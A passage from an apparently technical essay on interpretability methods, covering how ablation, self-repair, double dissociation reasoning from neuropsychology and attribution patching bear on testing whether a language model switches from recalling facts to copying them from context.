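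Struniawski suggests that both wrong words and altered stored values were responsible, but did not restore the stored values, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The results also depended on which moments were chosen. On the same 100 problems, removals in bursts did worse than thinly spread removals by 6 percentage points under one random schedule and by 17 under another, which had slightly fewer removals. A result from one window in one sentence could be just as unrepresentative.

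### Three ways to contain the damage

| Remedy | Changed words | Changed stored values | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Blocked | Still act | The text the model would have written |
| Scoring only the next token | Blocked | Blocked | Effects that build up over several tokens |
| Forcing the text and restoring the stored values | Blocked | Blocked after the window | Any work the mechanism did for later steps |

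Teacher forcing is the simplest remedy. Scoring only the next token is stricter. The researcher removes the heads at one token, records the scores there, and starts the next step from an intact run, so the removal doesn't affect later steps. However, a mechanism that works over several tokens may seem unimportant at each one.

The third remedy is to remove the mechanism for the whole window, then replace the keys and values stored during that window with those from an intact run on the same text. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) uses similar swaps to find where an edit's influence is stored. The researchers edited one activation before a model gave a two-digit number, then switched the edit off. The edited and unedited runs both began with 1, but one continued to 17 and the other to 15. "Transfer" puts stored keys and values from the edited run into the unedited one, and "rescue" does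 the opposite. Keys and values that weren't swapped also influenced the answer, so replacing only some of them may leave some of the removal's effects in place.

If recall at step 12 stored something that step 25 needs, restoring all the stored values hides that contribution. Comparing the results with and without restoration shows how much of the later loss came through stored values.

### What to put in place of the removed output

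*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output because nothing makes it neutral. The alternatives are to replace the output with its average (mean ablation) or with the component's output on a different input (resample ablation). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into its average and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In that study's preliminary tests, mean ablation hardly distinguished the suspected heads from a comparison group, since mean-ablating either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50.

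The choice of ablation method can decide the result. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the group of inputs they came from than on other groups. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation, not significant in any model under mean ablation, and absent under zero ablation. Sometimes the methods agree. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that has learned from its prompt to add one to every sum. Removing certain heads made the model return to ordinary addition under all three replacements the researchers used.

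For the Eiffel Tower sentence, the best default seems to be resampling activations from runs with unrelated leaflets of the same length, since this keeps the activations realistic. It also introduces information from those leaflets, so the researcher should average over many of them and repeat the main comparison with mean ablation.

The usual control for removing a mechanism is to remove a random set of components of the same size. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), cutting the connections of a circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence lowered accuracy to 0.52, while cutting equally many random connections left it at 0.98. Most random components matter little, so this test is easy to pass. A harder test uses sets whose removal does as much damage as removing the suspected mechanism.

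Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, built such a control for three heads in GPT-2 small. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, in how much damage their removal did, and in how far it shifted the output probabilities. A test for a switch should use the same matched sets in both windows. If removing them also does more damage before step 20 than after it, the early tokens are more fragile in general.

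### When other components make up for the loss

Even a well-controlled removal can understate what a mechanism does, because other parts of the model may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then raised the original answer's score more than it had before. Late MLPs that had been lowering that score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

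Measuring the response requires two quantities. A component's *direct effect* is what its output adds to a token's score without passing through any later component. The observed change in the score also includes everything that later components do differently. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = (change in the token's score) − (change in the component's direct effect)

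If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models on ordinary text and found self-repair in many later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the loss. They identified two causes. One is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to some smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

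change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · (original score) + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

If the original score is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of the loss. Across many layers, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation distorts the length most, which is another reason to avoid it.

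The other cause is a small number of neurons that partly cancel what the head writes. If the head adds 1 to a score and such a neuron then subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had any single explanation.

Gong and colleagues attribute compensation after a removal to backup components. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, three heads in GPT-2 small do much of the copying of the correct name. Removing all three reduced Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the three heads and held the eight at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

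To find backups that nobody has identified beforehand, the researchers remove each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank heads by how much their effect grows. Holding the top eight at their original outputs caused a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Removing the damage-matched sets of three instead of the main heads did not bring out the known backups, so the response is specific to the heads removed.

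### Counterweights in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this is the end of an existing reaction rather than a response to damage. On their account, the later components already react to the removed one in the intact model, by a fixed amount for each unit of its signal, and removing the signal stops that reaction.

They asked four models whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers set them to a series of values between and beyond the ones they take on a true statement and its false counterpart. If a is the neuron's value on the statement the model is reading and a′ its value on the counterpart, then setting it to v gives a *dose* of

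λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The dose is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway between the two values and −1 at the counterpart's value. For doses from −1 to 1, a later component's contribution E to the verdict followed a nearly straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution regardless of the neuron, and γ is how strongly the component reacts to it. Suppose own is −0.5 and γ is −1.5. The component then contributes −2 in the intact model, −0.5 at a dose of 0 and 1 at a dose of −1. A researcher who compared only the first and last values would see the component switch from opposing to helping, although γ never changed. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 reacted reliably. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with a negative γ *counterweights*.

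The formula also explains why ablations give such varied results. The dose depends on both the replacement value and the prompt. If a neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the signal well past the value for the opposite answer instead of removing it. Setting the neuron to 4, the average, gives a dose of 0. But if another pair of statements has values of 6 and 5, the same replacement of 4 gives a dose of −3.

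Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the name-moving heads in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads they examined showed a linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights, including five known backups. A head that earlier researchers had found to suppress copying was by far the strongest.

The two accounts differ less than their wording suggests. The backups that Gong and colleagues studied already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew steadily as more of the main heads were removed, which is roughly what a fixed γ would produce. The accounts still disagree about components that do nothing until a loss passes some threshold. The straight lines are evidence against such a threshold in the components tested, but the extra doses used to check them lay inside the fitted range, so other smooth curves might fit equally well. The main experiments also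 cover only a one-word verdict, and nobody has shown that the lines hold from one generation step to the next.

### What no effect after step 20 would mean

If removing recall has little or no effect after the suspected switch point, that alone does not show that recall has stopped working. Other parts of the model may compensate for the removal, and this self-repair varies a lot between tokens. Suppose recall directly adds 3 to the score of the right word at both step 10 and step 28. If self-repair restores 0.5 at step 10 and 2.8 at step 28, removing recall lowers the score by 2.5 at step 10 and by only 0.2 at step 28, which could be mistaken for a switch to another mechanism.

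If the 2.8 comes from backup components that were inactive before the removal, then recall contributed the full 3 in the intact run, and the ablation badly underestimates recall's control. Holding the later components at their outputs from the intact run during the removal recovers the 3.

If the 2.8 comes from counterweights, recall contributed 3 in the intact run and the counterweights offset 2.8 of it. Recall was active, but its net influence on the word was only 0.2, which the plain ablation measured correctly. Holding the later components fixed would then overstate recall's influence and distort the control share, although it corrects that share under the other account.

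Removing recall in stages can help distinguish idle backups from counterweights. The researcher moves the recall components' output towards its replacement value in four equal increments and records the later components' contributions after each one. An idle backup's contribution should stay near zero and then rise, while a counterweight's should change by about the same amount each time.

### When the removal causes the switch

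A more serious problem is that a test can create the change it was meant to detect. In a Brown University study, *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in writing. They then changed a digit in one step, so that "511 + 30" became "611 + 30", and checked whether the model continued with 641, which follows from the altered text, or 541, which fits the original problem. The model followed the altered text 39.3% of the time, averaged over five kinds of step.

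That suggests the model often ignores its written working. But when the researchers altered the hidden state in one of the middle layers (5 to 19) instead of the text, the model's answer mostly followed the alteration. They suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency in altered text and the model then draws its answer from elsewhere, so a change made after those layers would not be detected.

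To test this, they altered the text but forced the model to use attention patterns recorded on other, unaltered problems. At the step they studied most closely, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to change. When the forced patterns came from altered problems instead, it followed the altered number 14.7% of the time, so forcing a pattern from another problem does not by itself explain the increase. The model probably relies on the written number in an undisturbed run, and stops relying on it after the alteration because the number is wrong. The effect was weaker at most other steps, and the study covers only addition.

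Kang and colleagues introduced errors into the text without removing any components, but removing a component can easily produce such an error. If the researcher removes recall at step 5 and the model writes that the tower is in Lyon, the model may rely on the leaflet from then on. That switch to copying would be real, but it would not have happened in the intact run. Teacher forcing keeps the wrong word out of the text, though a damaged hidden state might still trigger the switch. The researcher should check whether the copying heads' attention to the leaflet rises after recall is removed and, if it does, repeat the test using those heads' attention patterns from the intact run.

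### Putting the mechanism back

Removing one mechanism does not necessarily bring back the other. In steering experiments by Farahani and colleagues, a small push towards copying worked at the subject, the last token or the misleading answer in the passage, with little loss of fluency. Recall needed a much larger push, which worked only at the misleading answer and made the output much less fluent. At the subject and the last token, this larger push reduced copying but did not bring back the remembered answer.

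Inducing copying takes a smaller push in more places than restoring recall does, but the push doesn't succeed more often. In Gemma2-2B, the best setting restored recall for 66% of one set of questions and induced copying for 34%, though the two tests used different passages.

The test therefore needs to show that the recalled word's score rises as well as that the copied word's score falls. With the "until 1950" leaflet, removing the copying heads for steps 20 to 29 might lower the score of 1950 without raising 1930 above the alternatives. That would show that the model needed copying to produce 1950, but not that recall would produce 1930 without it.

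The researcher should then restore the copying heads' original output at token 27 alone. If 1950 returns, copying at that step is enough to produce it. If it doesn't, the year also depends on copying at earlier steps in the window. The researcher should run the same test on recall, and also check that restoring recall can work at all. On a sentence written without a leaflet, restoring the removed recall output should bring back the remembered word.

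## Temporal double dissociation: what the crossed pattern shows

The researcher removes recall and copying in turn, before and after the suspected switch at step 20, which gives a two-by-two table of results. In a *temporal double dissociation*, removing recall lowers accuracy only before step 20, and removing copying lowers it only after. The accuracy losses in the table are invented, for 200 sentences like the one about the Eiffel Tower. The researcher feeds the original text, in which every word was the model's first choice, back to the model and measures accuracy as the percentage of those words that the model still ranks first.

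| Mechanism removed | Accuracy lost before step 20 | Accuracy lost from step 20 on |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60 points | 2 points |
| Copying | 3 points | 55 points |

A handover at step 20 would produce this pattern, but so could several other things.

### Why removing one mechanism is not enough

Suppose the researcher removes only recall and gets the top row. Recall may have stopped mattering at step 20, or the early words may be easier to disrupt. Names and dates have close rivals, while grammar leaves few alternatives to a word like "until". The top row could therefore appear even if recall contributed equally throughout. For example, if removing recall lowers the log-odds of every original word against its closest rival by 3, a word that started at 2 drops to −1 and is no longer the most likely word, while a word that started at 6 drops to 3 and remains the most likely.

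Neuropsychologists faced this problem when studying brain damage. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces their answer to a 1955 paper by Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Teuber argued that even if the damage spares touch, sight may simply be more vulnerable to it. He wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had trouble with touch but not sight, and he called the combination a double dissociation. Tim Shallice later gave the simpler example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so the patient has not necessarily lost a separate system for reading them.

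After brain surgery, the patient HM could repeat a string of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the leading theory of the time, which held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. The reverse case, the patient KF, did not fit the theory. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. In the test for a switch, the two removals correspond to the patients and the two periods to the tasks.

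### Testing the interaction directly

The interaction is the difference between the two rows' differences, here (60 − 2) − (3 − 55) = 110 points. The researcher should estimate this number and its margin of error instead of checking which of the four losses are statistically significant. For example, if removing copying lowers the score by 8 points in one period and 5 in the other, each with a standard error of 3.5, only the loss of 8 is significant by the usual standard. But the difference between the losses is 3, with a standard error of about 5, so there is no evidence that the periods differ. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, called for the same kind of direct comparison between a single patient's scores on two tasks.

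A study of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) shows how easily the shortcut misleads. In TMS, a coil held against the scalp delivers magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt the brain tissue underneath. De Graaf, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *FMRI Effective Connectivity and TMS Chronometry*, had 13 people judge either the angle between a clock's hands or, as a control, the hands' colour. Pulses over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, significantly slowed angle judgements when they began 67 milliseconds after the clock appeared. Pulses over a frontal area just missed significance at that time (p = 0.052) and reached it only when they began at 267 milliseconds. When the researchers compared the two sites directly, they found no significant difference in any time window (p = 0.50 to 0.85), so the separate tests don't establish that the parietal area acted first, as they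 had seemed to.

The frontal area lay deeper in several participants, which probably made the effect of the pulses more variable and harder to detect. Removals can also differ in effectiveness, for example if a researcher has found most of the recall components but only a third of the copying heads. A small loss means little unless the same removal causes a large loss elsewhere. Both removals in the crossed table meet this condition, with losses of 60 and 55.

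The tests by de Graaf and colleagues had at least 259 degrees of freedom, so they must have treated trials from the same person as independent. Words from the same sentence are not independent either, so a researcher should calculate the interaction for each sentence and base the margin of error on how much it varies between sentences.

### Crossed and uncrossed patterns

Even a large interaction can come from one mechanism. Suppose both removals damage the same general-purpose components, one mildly and the other severely. Performance on early words might fall in proportion to the damage, while performance on later words barely changes under mild damage but drops sharply under severe damage.

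| Mechanism removed | Accuracy lost before step 20 | Accuracy lost from step 20 on |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (mild damage) | 30 points | 5 points |
| Copying (severe damage) | 60 points | 90 points |

Here, removing copying does more damage than removing recall both before and after step 20. The results still look like a double dissociation, because removing recall does more damage before step 20 than after it, while removing copying does more damage after than before. Davies explains Shallice's remedy, which is to require that the comparison between patients, or here between the two removals, also reverses. It does in the original table, where removing recall does more damage than removing copying before step 20 (60 against 3) and less afterwards (2 against 55). Two amounts of damage to a single mechanism cannot produce this reversal, as long as more damage never improves accuracy.

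A crossed pattern also remains when the scale changes, for example from probability to log-odds, whereas an uncrossed one may disappear. Suppose the original word's log-odds are 5 before step 20 and 3 afterwards, and that in both periods removing recall lowers them by 2 and removing copying lowers them by 4. Before step 20, the word's probability is 95% without recall and 73% without copying. Afterwards, these probabilities are 73% and 27%. The gap between them grows from 22 to 46 percentage points, which looks like an interaction, but in log-odds the gap is 2 in both periods.

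In the crossed table, accuracy before step 20 is 40% without recall and 97% without copying. From step 20 on, it is 98% without recall and 45% without copying. On a log-odds scale, accuracy without recall is 3.9 lower than accuracy without copying in the early period and 4.1 higher in the late period. This reversal would appear on any scale that keeps the values in the same order.

### How one mechanism could still produce a crossed table

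In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) pointed out that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. They also objected to the assumption that each manipulation affects only one process, and thought most psychologists would reject that assumption.

Copying could produce such a case. Suppose the leaflet contradicts the early facts, for instance by placing the tower in Lyon. Suppose also that the "recall" heads mainly suppress copying, as Ortu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Removing these heads strengthens copying, which turns "Paris" into "Lyon" but does no harm later, where the original words match the leaflet. Removing the copying heads weakens copying, which harms only the later words. The losses would cross even though both removals changed the strength of copying, in opposite directions.

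Hobot, Klincewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, describe a similar problem with brain stimulation. Exciting one area may inhibit another that a task depends on. If two areas inhibit each other, stimulating each one can give a crossed result that links each task to the wrong area.

Dunn and Kirsner's solution is to look for a *reversed association*, in which performance on two tasks sometimes changes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, set out the reasoning formally. Let p be the strength of a single process, and let the accuracies in the two periods be

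early = f(p) and late = g(p)

If each function only rises or only falls as p increases, the two accuracies either always move together or always move in opposite directions. A reversed association includes both kinds of change, so p alone cannot explain it.

For the Eiffel Tower test, the researcher could add a condition that removes both mechanisms. Suppose this lowers accuracy from the intact model's level both before step 20, to 38%, and afterwards, to 43%. In contrast, removing only copying leaves early accuracy higher than removing only recall does (97% versus 40%), but late accuracy lower (45% versus 98%). A change in the strength of copying alone could not produce both results. The losses of 2 and 3 points in the original table also support this conclusion, but they could be noise.

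Henson, writing about how to identify separate modules in the brain, also argues for using two measures. He thinks a crossed interaction on one measure is uninformative if both the measure and the underlying processes may be nonlinear. The calculation above meets this objection by treating early and late accuracy as two measures, provided each accuracy only rises or only falls as the process gets stronger.

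A reversed association can occur even when the two processes are not independent. In a counterexample by Kadlec and van Rooij, one process contributes p to performance and another contributes −p², so the strength of one fully determines the other. Their sum, p − p², rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls, which is enough to allow a reversed association. Copying could therefore depend on recall and still pass this test.

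The two mechanisms might also be parts of a single mechanism. Shallice gave the example of two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each can see where the other cannot, but they have not lost two different visual systems. A model might likewise have one broad mechanism for retrieving information, with some heads that specialise in names and others in descriptions. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* raises a related difficulty with mechanisms that overlap almost completely.

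Selection can also create the crossed pattern. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a neural network with only one mechanism. They explained these as the two tails of a bell curve, since a few cases of damage will happen to affect one task much more than the other, and a few will do the opposite. The same could happen if a researcher tried hundreds of heads and kept those whose removal best fitted the expected pattern. The researcher should therefore choose the heads on one set of sentences and measure the losses on another.

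Davies concludes that a double dissociation can never prove that two components are separate, but can make that explanation better supported than its rivals. For the Eiffel Tower model, a crossed table that held up with independently chosen heads and a joint removal would make a single mechanism unlikely, but it would not yet show that time caused the change.

### Early and late pulses to the brain

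Timed brain stimulation comes closest to the test proposed here, because a researcher can disrupt an area during only one part of a task. Wokke, Sligte and colleagues (2012), in *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation*, stimulated the areas where the cortex begins to process vision. Their analysis covered 11 people, who judged briefly moving patterns of dots. Some patterns contained a square frame that moved against the background, and others a frame with a separate square inside it. The visual system can notice either figure just by detecting edges, but to tell them apart it also has to work out which areas form a single surface.

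Pulses from 96 to 119 milliseconds after the pattern appeared reduced accuracy for both figures. Pulses from 236 to 259 milliseconds reduced it only for the frame with a square inside, and pulses between these periods affected neither. The gap makes it unlikely that the late effect was just a weaker version of the early one. But this is not a crossed pattern, because the early pulses also reduced accuracy for the frame with a square inside. The experiment also disrupted only one site, so it tests when that site matters, not whether processing moves from one site to another.

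In *Dynamic semantic cognition* (2018), Teige, Mollo and colleagues disrupted two sites in the left temporal lobe while people judged whether two words, shown in succession, were related. Some pairs were strongly linked, such as "pear" and "apple", and others weakly, such as "worm" and "apple". Pulses to the front of the lobe about 150 milliseconds after the second word appeared interfered with judgments of strong pairs, while pulses to an area further back, at the moment the second word appeared, interfered with judgments of weak pairs. The researchers suggest that the area further back holds the context from the first word, ready for the second.

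Each site therefore had its own critical time, but also its own kind of word pair. Both sites would have to affect the same kind of pair at different times to isolate the effect of time. The Eiffel Tower sentence has the same problem, because its early words are mostly names and dates and its later words describe a record. The model might recall names and copy descriptions wherever they occur.

Reversing the order of the facts would test whether the switch depends on the kind of word or on its position in the text. The sentence could begin "The tallest structure on Earth until 1930 was the Eiffel Tower" and then give the place, builder and completion date. If removing copying now hurts the beginning and removing recall hurts the end, the kind of word determines which mechanism the model uses. If removing recall still hurts the beginning and removing copying still hurts the end, position determines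 it.

*TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ* (Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "time-specific double dissociation" for another pattern. This small study of moral judgement analysed 16 people. Each received pulses over either a frontal area or an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and judged whether actions in moral dilemmas were appropriate. In "personal" dilemmas, someone harms another person directly, for example by pushing a stranger in front of a train to save five others. In "impersonal" dilemmas, the harm is less direct, for example when someone turns a switch to divert the train.

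The researchers tried pulses at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 seconds after the question appeared, and the two sites differed only at 2.5 seconds. At that point, frontal pulses raised the share of "inappropriate" answers to personal dilemmas from about 60% to about 80%, while pulses at the other site raised it for impersonal dilemmas. The effect of each site depended on the type of dilemma, but both effects occurred at the same time, so the experiment does not show one area taking over from another.

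The evidence is also weak. The difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas was borderline at the frontal site (p = 0.05) and not significant at the other site. The main comparison had a p-value of about 0.015, but correcting for the four time points would raise it to about 0.06.

### When the timing or the disturbance misleads

TMS pulses click, make muscles twitch and can hurt, so they may affect behaviour without disrupting the process being studied. De Graaf and colleagues found that responses slowed by about 6 milliseconds with each later time window, even with a fake coil. Participants seemed to wait for the pulses before answering. The researchers removed this trend by subtracting response times in the colour task from those in the angle task.

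Jodzio, Piai and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of chronometric TMS for probing the time-course of word production*, found similar effects in a modified repeat of an earlier picture-naming study. They stimulated three language areas in 22 people at five different times. The most consistent result was that stimulating any of the three areas shortly before speech slowed naming. All three areas may matter at that point, but speech may also be easier to disturb when it is about to begin. People found stimulation of the frontal site the most uncomfortable, and including their discomfort ratings significantly improved the prediction of naming times.

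People also differed in how quickly they named the pictures. In the latest time window, they had already named 42% of the one-syllable pictures before the pulses arrived, so the researchers dropped that window from the main analysis. For two-syllable words, frontal pulses did not significantly slow naming when the researchers measured pulse timing from when the picture appeared. When the researchers instead measured backwards from each person's usual naming time for that picture, they found that pulses 125 to 100 milliseconds before that time slowed naming.

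Step 20 may come before the switch in one sentence and after it in another, so the researcher should count steps from each sentence's switch point, as estimated by a probe. Removing sets of heads matched for the damage their removal causes, both before and after the switch, would show whether early words are simply more fragile.

### Measuring the width of the transition

Even a perfect crossed pattern is consistent with both an abrupt handover and a gradual one if the two periods are far apart. The table below shows invented losses, in percentage points, from removing each mechanism for two steps at a time. The abrupt handover happens at step 20, and the gradual one runs from step 15 to step 25.

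| Steps | Abrupt: recall removed | Abrupt: copying removed | Gradual: recall removed | Gradual: copying removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 | 60 | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| 16–17 | 60 | 3 | 51 | 11 |
| 18–19 | 60 | 3 | 40 | 21 |
| 20–21 | 2 | 55 | 28 | 32 |
| 22–23 | 2 | 55 | 17 | 42 |
| 24–25 | 2 | 55 | 5 | 52 |
| 26–27 | 2 | 55 | 2 | 55 |

A researcher who tested only steps 14–15 and 26–27 would get the same crossed table in both cases. Longer periods that meet at step 20 do not solve the problem, because the gradual handover still produces a crossed pattern, with average losses of 54 and 8 points over steps 10 to 19 and 11 and 47 points over steps 20 to 29. Measuring how long the transition takes requires a series of narrow windows.

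The width of the windows limits what such a series can detect. De Graaf and colleagues started their pulses 100 milliseconds apart and note that they could not have separated events closer together than that. Wokke and colleagues tested 14 time points, 20 milliseconds apart, but only in a pilot with four people. They used the pilot to choose the three windows for the main experiment, not to measure how abruptly each critical period began or ended.

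With a language model, a researcher can use windows of a single step, but needs enough data to estimate the effects. With 200 sentences and one word from each, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. In the gradual case, removing copying lowers accuracy by only about 5 points more with each step, so neighbouring steps would be hard to tell apart, though the trend over ten steps would be clear. The researcher would also have to limit how much each removal affects later steps and allow for sentences that switch at different steps.

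Accuracy can also make a blend of mechanisms look like a complete switch. Suppose that before step 20, recall adds 4 to the original word's score and copying adds 1, while the closest rival scores 2. Removing copying leaves the word in first place with 4, but removing recall drops it to 1, below the rival. If the two contributions swap after step 20, only removing copying reduces accuracy, yet the control share has moved only from 0.2 to 0.8 and both mechanisms influence every word. Researchers should therefore report changes in the scores as well as in accuracy.

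### A crossed result without a time axis

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) reports a double dissociation in Pythia-410M, a small open language model. The researchers treated each hidden state as an arrow and changed either its direction or its length, moving the tip the same distance in both cases. They then measured how much the *loss* rose, which is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, and how much accuracy fell when the model had to prefer a correct sentence such as "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs".

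With a displacement of 5, where arrows are typically 15 to 25 long, rotation raised the loss by 3.76 and a change of length raised it by 0.70. On the grammar test, rotation lowered accuracy only from 89.5% to 87.9%, while a change of length lowered it to 69.1%. Rotation did more damage to the loss and a change of length did more damage to grammar accuracy, so this crossed pattern does not depend on the scale of either measure. The pattern does not hold for every model. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which normalises its hidden states differently, changing the length raised the loss about five times as much as rotation did when the displacement was small.

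Vardhan and Teja disturbed every token position at once, so their result does not distinguish early steps from late ones. Direction and length are properties of one vector, not separate sets of components like recall and copying heads. A temporal double dissociation would require disturbing each of two mechanisms separately, at early steps and at late steps.

The experiments by Struniawski, by Gong and colleagues, and by Merrill and Srivastava do not have that design either, so none of them shows a temporal double dissociation in a language model, though other published work may.

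## Whether different attribution methods agree on the switch

Patching or removing a mechanism requires knowing which components belong to it, and a large model has too many to patch one by one at every step. Researchers therefore often begin with attribution methods that need less compute. Two of these methods may both pick recall components before step 20 and copying heads after it, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each method has a 20% chance of missing an important component. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. If they share an approximation that fails on the same components, both miss it 20% of the time, because the second method catches nothing that the first one missed.

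Most attribution methods rely on gradients. They also usually compare the same original run with the same donor run, so a badly chosen donor can distort all their results.

### Replacing many patches with one gradient

Let M(a) be the score of 1950 minus the score of 1930 at step 28, as a function of one head's activation a. If the head's activation in the donor run is a + δ, the exact effect of the patch is M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion gives

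M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

Here g is the gradient at a, and H (the Hessian) describes how the gradient changes as a changes. *Attribution patching* keeps only the first term, g·δ. With a gradient of 0.5 and a δ of 4, it estimates an effect of 2.

This takes much less computation, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every component at every position. A full set of patching maps for the Eiffel Tower sentence took 784 patched passes for one type of component. Each backward pass starts from the score at one step and fills that step's column in every map, so 28 backward passes, plus the original and donor runs, cover all types of component.

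*Integrated gradients* refines the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between a and a + δ before multiplying by δ. If only one component changes along this path, the result approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows, but each component needs its own passes. The version in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* needs less compute because it moves the whole input from one prompt to the other and scores all components together. Its gradients therefore also reflect changes elsewhere in the model, so its result may not converge to the effect of patching one component alone.

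*Relevance patching* replaces the gradient with a signal that divides the output score among the components of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant across layers. It still multiplies that signal by the same δ from the same donor run.

### How a saturated response hides a large effect

Attribution patching works badly when the score has levelled off. Suppose

M(a) = 10 / (1 + e^(−a))

This curve flattens out as the score nears 0 or 10. If a is 6 in the original run and 0 in the donor run, the exact patch lowers the score from 9.98 to 5, an effect of −4.98. But the curve is almost flat at a = 6, with a gradient of about 0.025, so attribution patching estimates an effect of only −0.15. In the other direction, from 0 to 6, the true effect is 4.98, but attribution patching estimates 15.

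This error can look like a switch. Suppose a recall component has an activation of 1 before step 20 and 6 afterwards, and the donor's activation is 0 throughout. The size of its exact effect rises from 2.31 to 4.98, while the size of the estimate falls from 1.97 to 0.15. Recall would seem to fade when its effect had more than doubled. A component that acts like a switch may well have a response of this shape, so attribution patching could be least reliable for the components a researcher most needs to measure.

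### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to how later layers respond to a patch. Earlier corrections were based on the component itself, for example on the curvature of a neuron's activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than not correcting them.

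Their own correction adds the second term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, measured through the whole network. The software does not have to compute all of H. It differentiates g·δ once more, which takes one extra backward pass. When δ is large, the researcher can divide it into K smaller steps and correct each one, and the limit on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K². For the saturated curve above, the methods give:

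| Method | Effect of changing a from 6 to 0 |
|---|---|
| Exact patch | −4.98 |
| Attribution patching | −0.15 |
| One second-order correction | −0.59 |
| Second-order corrections in five steps | −4.88 |
| Integrated gradients at five points | −4.98 |

Zhang and Wang also use the second term as a warning. Their reliability score is

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|

For the patch from 6 to 0, R is about 3, far above the 0.3 threshold used to flag a component. For the patch from 0 to 6, R is 0 because the curve has no curvature at its midpoint, yet the estimate of 15 is three times too large, so a low R doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

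The correction helped much more on some tasks than on others. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. "Names" means sentences like the one about John and Mary, and "facts" means completing a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
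| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

A single correction overshot in Pythia-410M and doubled the error. In the name task, exact patching ranked a GPT-2 small head that detects repeated words 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The reliability score flagged this head, and one correction moved it up to 12th.

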